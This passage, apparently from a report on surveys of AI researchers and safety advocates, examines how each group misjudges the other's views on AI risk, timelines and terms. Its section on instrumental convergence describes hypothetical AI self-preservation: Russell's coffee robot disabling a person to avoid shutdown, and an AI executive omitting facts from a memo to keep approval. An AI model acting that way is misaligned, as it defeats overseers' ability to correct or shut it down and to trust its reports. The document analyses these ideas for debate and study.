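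The tendency to answer "about half" is a more serious problem here than in the climate study. The average guess on scaling, 47%, is close to what people would produce if they had no idea, and the guesses varied a lot. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that some respondents may have had no real picture of their colleagues' views on scaling, rather than a false one. The accurate guesses about AGI may not reflect knowledge either, because people who simply answer "about half" will be right whenever opinion is evenly split. This explanation works less well for the catastrophe question, where the average guess was accurate at 13 points below half.

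More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. Those who were completely confident missed by 21 points on average, compared with about 18 for those who were only slightly confident.

The "actual" share can be wrong too. Respondents guessed the views of all 6,323 researchers, but the team knew the views of only 327. The guess of 47% could be right about the whole field only if researchers who disagreed with the scaling statement were more than four times as likely to take part as those who agreed. A bias that large is hard to believe, but a smaller one is quite possible. The sample was mostly academic, and academics and industry researchers gave different answers on related questions. For example, 82% of academics thought private companies had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry.

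The wording on catastrophe was loose as well. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post about the results, a member of the team wrote that respondents had interpreted the question in many different ways, with some imagining an unreliable system that launches weapons by mistake. A commenter pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not completely impossible" to another. Respondents gave their own answers and guessed their colleagues' answers using the same wording, so comparing the two is still fair. But the accurate guess shows only that researchers knew how many colleagues would agree with that sentence, not that they knew how likely their colleagues thought a catastrophe was.

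All these figures are dated. Respondents had in mind large language models such as GPT-3, and their opinions about scaling and their guesses about their colleagues' views have probably changed a great deal since.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a later survey of experts on the prospect of computers with subjective experience, used part of the method. The experts guessed their own group's median answer to one question, which was what share of citizens would believe that such minds existed ten years after the first one appeared. AI research and policy experts guessed a median of 54%, and the actual median was 57.5%. Philosophers, scientists and social scientists guessed 62%, and the actual median was 66%. Both errors were small enough to be due to chance.

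Respondents in most of these surveys also had nothing to gain from guessing carefully. For questions that can't be settled for a long time, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends scoring participants in forecasting tournaments on how well they predict one another's judgments. A 2022 tournament on existential risk used this method, and according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the forecasters who predicted others best also gave the lowest probabilities for AI risk. This doesn't show that the low probabilities were correct, because if most participants thought the risk was low, anyone who agreed with them would have found their answers easier to predict.

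### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed people on the safety side: about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the researchers, and AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds the effective altruists. The company found nearly all respondents by posting on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible person who took part.

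Each respondent rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements were first worded as "I think X" and later as "I think the community believes X".

The alignment researchers misjudged one another's views on several points. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were.

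Alignment researchers predicted that their community would consider capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, incompatible with alignment, but most of them rejected the idea that the two goals were mutually exclusive. This is the most important result for relations with developers, because even a friendly, sincere researcher could easily have overstated the field's hostility to a developer who asked how it felt about developers' work.

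Even so, more than 60% of the researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. They misjudged some of their colleagues' views but accurately predicted which lines of alignment research those colleagues found promising.

The effective altruists overestimated their community's enthusiasm for work on AI risk. They expected the community to give AI and other existential risks an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 as a cause, but the actual average was 3.84. Most of them considered AI risk a promising cause, though they expected others to call it very promising.

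AE Studio's survey has a weakness that the NLP survey avoids, because it asked respondents what the community as a whole believed rather than how many people agreed. If 60% of a community agrees with a statement, every well-informed member could truthfully say that the community agrees with it. A chart would then show 100% agreement in the predictions and 60% in the actual answers, although nobody had made a mistake. AE Studio suggests that a future version could ask people to predict the full spread of answers.

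For this reason, the most reliable results are the reversals, where most people held one view and thought the community held the opposite. The findings on AGI within five years and on capabilities research are both reversals. The gap between "promising" and "very promising" is weaker evidence.

A reply to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* called the effective altruist result overstated and cited much larger surveys of the same movement. In those surveys, global poverty was only marginally ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both. If the larger surveys are right, respondents guessed their community's views more accurately than AE Studio's comparison suggests, and part of the apparent error came from the sample.

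### What each group thinks of the other

The NLP and AE Studio surveys each measure how well members of one community know that community's views. They can't show what developers think safety advocates believe, or the reverse. An NLP researcher could correctly guess that a third of the field fears a catastrophe and still be very wrong about what a typical safety advocate thinks. Neither survey can measure false polarization either, because that requires guesses about two groups.

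The closest thing to a two-sided test concerns AI consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Some respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and also guessed the median answers of the researchers and the public.

| | Researchers' median | Public's median |
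|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 25% | 30% |
| Researchers' average guess | 44% | 53% |
| Public's average guess | 48% | 44% |

Every guess was too high, by between 14 and 23 points. Because people overestimated both groups, subtracting one guess from the other cancels most of the error. The researchers thought the groups were 9 points apart when the actual distance was 5, so their false polarization was only 4 points. The public's guesses were 4 points apart, which is nearly correct, but they put the groups in the wrong order, a mistake that a measure of distance alone doesn't detect.

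Other respondents gave the year by which they thought conscious AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2050 among both researchers and the public. Each group's median guess for its own members was also 2050, but the median researcher guessed 2040 for the public, and the median member of the public guessed 2035 for researchers. Researchers therefore perceived a 10-year gap between the two groups, and the public a 15-year gap, when the medians were the same.

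Whether this survey shows mild or clear false polarization therefore depends on the choice of format. Its findings don't transfer directly to the dispute over AI risk, because it dealt with the public and consciousness rather than safety advocates and danger.

No published survey appears to have asked AI developers and safety advocates to predict each other's answers. A simple survey could ask both groups for the probability of an AI catastrophe, using the same definition and time limit, and then ask everyone to guess each group's median answer. In the surveys of their own beliefs, AI researchers gave a median of 10% and safety leaders 25%, a gap of 15 points. If developers guessed 5% for their own group and 60% for safety advocates, they would perceive a gap of 55 points, of which 40 would be false polarization. If they guessed 10% and 30%, only 5 points would be false polarization.

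Recruitment would be harder because frontier-lab staff seldom answer surveys. The surveyors would also have to tell respondents whether people who work on safety at a lab count as advocates or developers, so that everyone was guessing about the same groups.

The direct evidence on how the two sides see each other is so far anecdotal. One reader interested in alignment commented that the NLP results were a pleasant surprise, having expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously, prioritize its risks or think it could be catastrophic. NLP researchers themselves had guessed the share who think it could be catastrophic to within one percentage point.

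## Survey questions and terms that make similar views look opposed

Readers can get a wrong idea of what researchers think even from accurately reported surveys. In one survey from 2024, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In another from the same year, half of AI researchers put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% or more. The same researchers could have given both answers, but a developer who knows only the 3% figure may take safety advocates for a fringe, and an advocate who knows only the 50% figure may expect most developers to be frightened.

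### What worries researchers most

The 3% comes from a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), who suspected that a few powerful voices were distorting the public debate about AI. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large preprint site since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

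One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote answers. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

No single worry dominated. Malicious use came top with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%. However, some closely related worries went into other categories:

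| Category | Share of answers | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | A rogue AI takes over and humans die out |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People rely on AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves their interests |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is coming and people aren't ready for it |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans lose power as AI becomes more capable |

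AI Impacts' question about extinction also covers disempowerment, so a researcher who fears disempowerment counts towards the AI Impacts result but not towards UCL's 3.4%. The four categories add up to 10%. The true combined share is probably a little lower, because some answers belong to more than one category and some worries about alignment concern everyday decisions rather than catastrophe. Even so, broader categories could have produced a figure two or three times as high from the same answers.

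Broader categories would also have raised the percentages for the other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. No matter how the team grouped the answers, most researchers named something other than losing control of AI.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, published the result under a title whose answer to whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat is "Our survey suggests not". That answer goes further than the data, because the team asked what worried people most, and they could also have been concerned about the existential threat without ranking it first. Karanam adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

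### How one person can fit both results

People who name a top worry are ranking it above other problems, not estimating how likely any of them is. A probability estimate measures how likely one outcome seems without comparing it to anything else.

A hypothetical image-recognition researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that fake videos will distort an election in the next few years, and a 10% chance that AI will one day cause human extinction or something similar. Fake videos come up at work every week, and extinction perhaps twice a year. In the UCL survey, this researcher would write "fake videos" and join the 97% who did not name existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, the same researcher would write "10%" and join the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance.

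A person can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos. Worry depends on a harm's probability and size, but also on how soon it might come, how easy it is to picture and whether anything can be done about it. Many people would put their chance of dying of heart disease above 10% and still say they worry most about money or their children. A safety advocate might object that nobody who worries more about fake videos really believes the 10% figure, but that would follow only if people worried in proportion to the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

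If the two surveys reached people with similar views, at least 47% of researchers would give a probability of at least 10% without naming existential risk, since 51% gave such a probability and only 3.4% named existential risk. Even if all four categories in the table count as existential risk, the figure would be at least 41%.

Neither team asked the same people both questions, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, came close. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But when they chose their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Shares are bound to be low with so many options, because if everyone picks three of 24 risks, the average risk gets 12.5%. A writer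 could use these results to report either that experts see a threat of catastrophe from most kinds of AI risk, or that nearly three-quarters of them don't rank weapons and cyberattacks among their main concerns.

### What the samples and dates could explain

The difference in dates is unlikely to matter much, because the researchers answered the two surveys only about five months apart.

The samples differ more. UCL wrote to people who had posted preprints, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. AI Impacts wrote to authors at leading AI venues, who may take very capable AI more seriously. In UCL's data, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. This suggests that even a sample made up entirely of the first group would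 have produced a figure of a few per cent. Karanam also found that about the same share of respondents in industry and academia named existential risk.

Both surveys also had low response rates. UCL reported a rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. Katja Grace of AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the number of responses UCL analysed, and notes that UCL does not appear to have measured how non-respondents differed. AI Impacts had a response rate of about 10%. If people who dismiss the danger ignored one survey more than the other, that could explain some of the gap between the results, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

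O'Donovan and colleagues have a deeper objection to the AI Impacts survey. They think asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats these researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

### Whether the questions make researchers sound more worried

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis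 of each risk instead.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions raised human extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist.

Part of Grace's reply is that AI Impacts asked about the danger in several ways. Every respondent saw a question about "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI and one of three versions of the extinction question. The 2023 medians for these four wordings were 5%, 5%, 10% and 5%. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

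The three versions of the extinction question do not require people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, and their medians were no lower than the median for the question that does. This deals well with Dietterich's point about HLMI.

It is a weaker answer to his complaint about the perspective behind the survey, because all four wordings mention extinction, so comparing them can't show what researchers would have said without that prompt. The one median of 10% is also odd. It came from the version that counts only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, while the version with no conditions, which includes those disasters, had a median of 5%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Mentioning loss of control may have led some people to give higher estimates, although rounding could also explain the difference.

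In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The wording could therefore determine whether a headline read "most researchers" or "a minority". But even the lowest figure is over a third, so Dietterich's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but a much weaker reason to think that hardly anyone is worried.

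Grace also discusses a much larger effect that Karger and colleagues found in 2023. They showed one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates in the usual format.

Grace doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts results. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and researchers who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good argument against reading "5%" as "almost zero". It is harder to rule out that many people have no settled estimate and produce one to suit the question.

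### 2042 or 2098

The choice of question changes researchers' forecasts of timing even more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 2024 survey put the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2042, but the date for a 50% chance of the automation of all occupations at 2098. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should not have had systematically different views.

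The dates researchers give for machines doing every task and every occupation should logically be close together, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. In the 2023 round, the dates were 69 years apart. Commenting on that round in *AI Impacts Survey*, TheZvi asked whether researchers really expected humanity to build AI that does everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

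AI Impacts thinks the different definitions and wording may contribute to the gap. "Every task" may make people think of an abstract, very capable machine, while "every occupation" may remind them of judges, nurses and priests. People may then consider laws and customers' preferences, which affect whether a machine gets the job but not whether it could do it.

A safety advocate who quotes 2042 and a developer who quotes 2098 may believe they disagree by half a century, although both dates come from the same survey. Each might have given the other's date if asked the other's question.

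### A guess about a panel, reported as a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published early results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had actually asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

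The two questions have different answers unless the expert trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, the expert expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share *b* to choose "rapid" anyway. The expert's best guess is then:

*expected share of the panel = p × a + (1 − p) × b*

An expert who gives rapid progress only a 4% chance could reach 23% this way by expecting 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 20% to call it rapid if it isn't (0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20%). An expert who gives it a 28% chance could also reach 23% by expecting a more cautious panel, with shares of 70% and 5% (0.28 × 70% + 0.72 × 5%). Readers therefore can't work out from the reported 23% how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is.

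The institute had reported experts' predictions of the panel's views as the experts' own views. It accepted the criticism and corrected the text, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked such a complicated question because in 2030 it can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, even if people are still arguing about which scenario came true. But at least one participant later admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so even the corrected figure mixes answers to different questions.

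The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's other findings do not depend on it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, in April and May 2026, in which the institute asked the panel about timelines for a rapid scenario.

### Terms that the groups use differently

People who never read a survey can still misunderstand each other if they use the same word for different things.

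**"AI safety."** O'Donovan and colleagues use this term for a field that puts existential and speculative risks first, and they present their 3% figure as a corrective to it. The 2019 survey of researchers described AI safety much more broadly and included making systems more robust. A reader who knows only the narrower UCL meaning may be puzzled that most researchers want more safety research when so few name existential risk as their main worry. The ambiguity also affected the UCL data. When a respondent wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", the team filed the answer under unspecified fears.

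**"AGI."** When the UCL team asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. The team acknowledges that respondents had different things in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr. The survey of safety leaders earlier that year defined AGI based on the ability to do more than 90% of jobs. Brockman and the safety leaders could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree about everything Astra can do.

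Even specialists mix up these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". But AI Impacts' respondents were estimating when machines would beat people at every task, which is a much higher bar. Readers of the paper could conclude that researchers expect far slower progress than those researchers actually do.

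Some terms cause less confusion than people expect. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in fairly similar ways, but disagreed widely about when such an event would happen and how fast.

A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates of "p(doom)" by people who have worked at frontier labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

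Ranking these people from least to most worried would be a mistake. Suppose someone agrees with Williams's 70%, thinks there is a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and believes that either would cut the risk to 10%. That person's overall estimate would be 40%, lower than Irving's.

Summaries can easily omit these conditions. One attached to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes Hubinger's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortens the time limit by years, to "this decade". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* explains that Hubinger was giving a personal view about future systems and considers the risk from current models low.

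Estimates of AI risk can also refer to disasters of different sizes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* puts two 10% estimates side by side. One, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, is the chance that AI kills everybody. The other, from the study of 272 experts, is the chance of a catastrophe that could mean a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or $100 billion in losses.

**"Pause."** Many people would describe Dario Amodei's delay of a training run at Anthropic as a pause, although Amodei opposes pausing. The delay is consistent with his opposition if "a pause" means a halt across the whole industry. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, has instead raised the possibility of a temporary limit on new capabilities if safety work can't keep up, according to Financial Express. Anyone who takes "pause" to mean a permanent ban will misunderstand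 Coxon.

**"Slow down."** Amodei called for a slower pace of development that September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. SMARTmania reports that Irving thought this was not enough, because companies could stop on their own. Sandle reports that more than half of researchers favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development, and all three people might count towards that figure. A developer who reads the figure as support for stopping will overestimate how radical these researchers are.

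The AI Impacts question about pace measures which rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic, so someone can choose "slower" and still oppose every law that might slow progress. In the UCL survey, "slowing progress" is a category of worry, and the 1% of answers in it came from researchers who feared that AI development would stall.

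## Limited knowledge of the other side's arguments

People can agree on what their terms mean and still not know each other's reasons. A summary of an argument usually gives the conclusion without the steps that lead to it. Anyone who has heard only the summary has to guess the steps, and a wrong guess can make the argument look foolish.

For example, pharmacists tell people who take certain heart medicines to avoid grapefruit because it blocks an enzyme that breaks down the drug, so normal doses can build up in the blood. A patient who thinks the warning means that grapefruit is poisonous may dismiss it because they have eaten grapefruit and felt fine. They may then trust pharmacists less, even though pharmacists don't believe grapefruit is poisonous either.

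### The evil machine and the coffee robot

Many safety advocates rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources. In the version popular in films and headlines, a machine becomes evil or conscious and turns on its makers. One expert in Field's 2025 survey named this version as the top misconception about catastrophic risk.

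Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent safety advocates, also rejects the popular version. In a passage that AI Impacts showed to researchers in 2016, he wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

Russell's usual example, which he set out in a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose a person will switch the robot off before it finishes with probability *p*, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. The robot gains *R* points for fetching the coffee and loses *c* points for pressing the button.

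*expected score if it leaves the person alone = (1 − p) × R*

*expected score if it presses the button = R − c*

Pressing the button scores higher whenever *p × R* is greater than *c*. In Russell's example, nobody has told the robot that disabling people is bad, so *c* is zero and any chance of being switched off makes pressing the button the higher-scoring choice. If the coffee is worth 100 points and *p* is 1%, the robot's expected score is 99 if it leaves the person alone and 100 if it presses the button. The robot doesn't need hatred, consciousness or a fear of death to press it. Almost any other goal would give the same result.

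### What informed developers object to

The 2019 exchange began with an opinion piece in which Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell had already told Vanity Fair that people had explained the real argument for that fear to LeCun "in very simple terms", though a reader of the piece could easily assume that LeCun knew only the version shown in films.

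Russell mistook LeCun's disagreement for ignorance, but LeCun could state the argument accurately and said he understood it. He thought it would matter only in a world where people were clever enough to build such a machine but stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards.

LeCun's safeguards in effect raise *c*. If the designers deduct 50 points for disabling a person, pressing the button scores only 50 and the robot leaves the person alone. Zador added that people would retaliate, which makes an attack even less worthwhile. He also said that an all-powerful robot could protect itself harmlessly by putting a force field around its off switch.

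Russell replied that safety researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Designers would have to assign a penalty to force fields, locked doors and every other way for the robot to keep itself running, including ways they haven't thought of. Any that they left unpenalized would score 100, more than the 99 points for doing nothing. LeCun expected designers to correct such mistakes as they appeared, and argued that changing a machine's objectives is much easier than changing a person's.

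Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and considers AI dangerous, makes a stronger objection. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects the idea that an argument about incentives can prove that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. The essay came out in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

Amodei thinks the argument has a hidden assumption that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead learn a wide range of humanlike motivations from human writing. A system with such motivations might never do the coffee robot's calculation, whatever the value of *c*.

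Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic safety advocates, answers that a system with a hundred goals also has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't pursue any of them when it is off. His reply addresses the word "one" in Amodei's objection, but not the possibility that AI systems don't choose actions by calculating which outcome scores highest. Some people who fear a catastrophe concede that current language models don't choose actions this way, but expect that later systems will because the method works so well.

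Philosophers are also divided on how much the argument establishes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may not help much with prediction, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the claim, and that none of the claim's leading defences establishes one. A developer can therefore accept the mathematics behind the coffee robot example and still doubt that real systems will take power from humanity.

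### Field's survey of 111 experts

If developers often reject the safety arguments because they know only the popular version, those who know the literature should be more worried. Field tested this in the 2025 survey. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also held. About 10% of those invited replied.

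Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements formed two clusters, and people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others in it.

| Statement (shortened) | Cluster | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Controllable tool | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
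| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | Controllable tool | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | Uncontrollable agent | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

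The groups barely differed on whether advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation, a claim close to what instrumental convergence predicts. They differed far more on whether people could always turn the AIs off.

The clusters also don't divide the experts into two camps. In Field's summary, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, one percentage point higher than in the table. Since 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can deserve attention and still be smaller than people say.

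Few of the experts knew the safety literature well. Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Yet 51% expected drives for self-preservation, so some must have held the idea without being familiar with the term.

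People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risks. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. People who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

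### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between reading about AI safety and worrying about it fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people who were already worried sought out books on the subject. Jobs in AI safety can also contribute to the correlation, since they attract worried people and require them to do the reading.

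The numbers are small enough that the safety researchers' answers matter a great deal. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% who trusted the off switch were about four people. If all ten or so safety researchers were among the 25 and none of them trusted it, the share among the other 15 would be about 27%. The gap between 27% and 41% depends on a few answers. Field also notes that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

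The survey included an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. Three of the four passages were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show how people respond to reading the arguments at greater length.

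For *Interviews*, the researcher Vael Gates spoke at length with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Most had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates explained the arguments before asking for an opinion. To illustrate instrumental convergence, Gates described an AI chief executive that notices its plans fail when people shut it down, and so leaves information out of a memo to keep their approval. At some point, 55 of the 91 researchers who responded called the argument valid and 51 called it invalid, including 15 who did both. The most common objections were that nobody would design the system's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. LeCun had made much the same points in 2019, so many developers evidently still disagree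 after hearing the real argument.

Researchers who had already heard of alignment were only modestly more likely to accept another argument, that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended. A little over 60% of those who knew the term called this argument valid, compared with just over half of those who didn't.

Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The follow-up didn't record in which direction their beliefs had changed, and there was no comparison group. Still, this suggests that an hour or so of conversation affects beliefs more than a short passage does. Gates's results also predate ChatGPT, and one person did most of the work of categorizing the answers.

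### What developers thought the worried had misunderstood

Developers have long believed that safety advocates misunderstand AI research. For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts asked 118 machine-learning researchers how much of people's concern about future risks from AI was due to such misunderstandings. Grace (2017) reports in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that most thought a large part of it was. She adds that the researchers may still have had concerns of their own.

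Of these researchers, 74 described the most important misunderstandings. AI Impacts sorted their answers into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one. The last column below compares the main categories with AI in late 2026.

| What people get wrong, according to researchers in 2016 | Answers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They underestimate how far off AGI is at the current rate | 13 | Weakened, since researchers now expect it much sooner |
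| They think AI will control us or be in conflict with us | 11 | Unresolved |
| They overestimate what AI can do now | 10 | Overtaken as a description of AI |
| They underestimate how far AI is from general, open-ended tasks | 9 | Largely overtaken for work on a computer |
| They expect humans to become obsolete | 7 | Unresolved |
| Fiction influences them too much | 7 | Could still be true |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 | Partly overtaken on "human-like", unresolved on "sentient" |
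| They think AI will go outside its programming | 5 | Overtaken, since developers now train most behaviour |

The three categories about AI's abilities and its distance from AGI received 32 mentions between them. Grace thought they expressed the same view at different levels of detail. As she paraphrased it, AI looked impressive in a few examples, but those were a large part of what it could do. It needed precisely specified problems and often failed on slight variations. Nobody knew how to make it general, and even building an AI that could get by in the world as well as a rat seemed wildly ambitious.

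That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but later systems have made most of it out of date, although nobody has yet built a robot that could live like a rat. Researchers themselves greatly underestimated progress in their answers to other questions in the AI Impacts survey. They gave AI a 25% chance of writing a good high-school history essay within ten years, and a 5% chance each of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for students, and of proving theorems fit for the top journals. AI has since done all three.

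Two of the less common complaints look weaker now than they did in 2016. One was that people expected AI to be human-like, which was then a beginner's mistake. Ten years later, Amodei, who heads a frontier lab, describes his models as having humanlike motivations. The other was about the idea of AI going outside its programming, which made little sense when programmers wrote most of the rules. Today's models learn their behaviour in training, and Amodei says that how they apply it to new situations has repeatedly proved "mysterious and unpredictable".

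Grace took the researchers' criticism seriously, and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But in later AI Impacts surveys, researchers forecast earlier dates than they had before. Grace also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. She had a weak impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, and so suppose that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. Nick Bostrom's case fits this impression, since he worried a great deal but expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did.

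The question also didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so it covered both Russell's mathematical worry and what Grace called reporters' concerns about "killer sex robots". When researchers in the survey read Russell's own statement of the problem, two-thirds considered it at least moderately important, but only a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI.

### What safety advocates may not know

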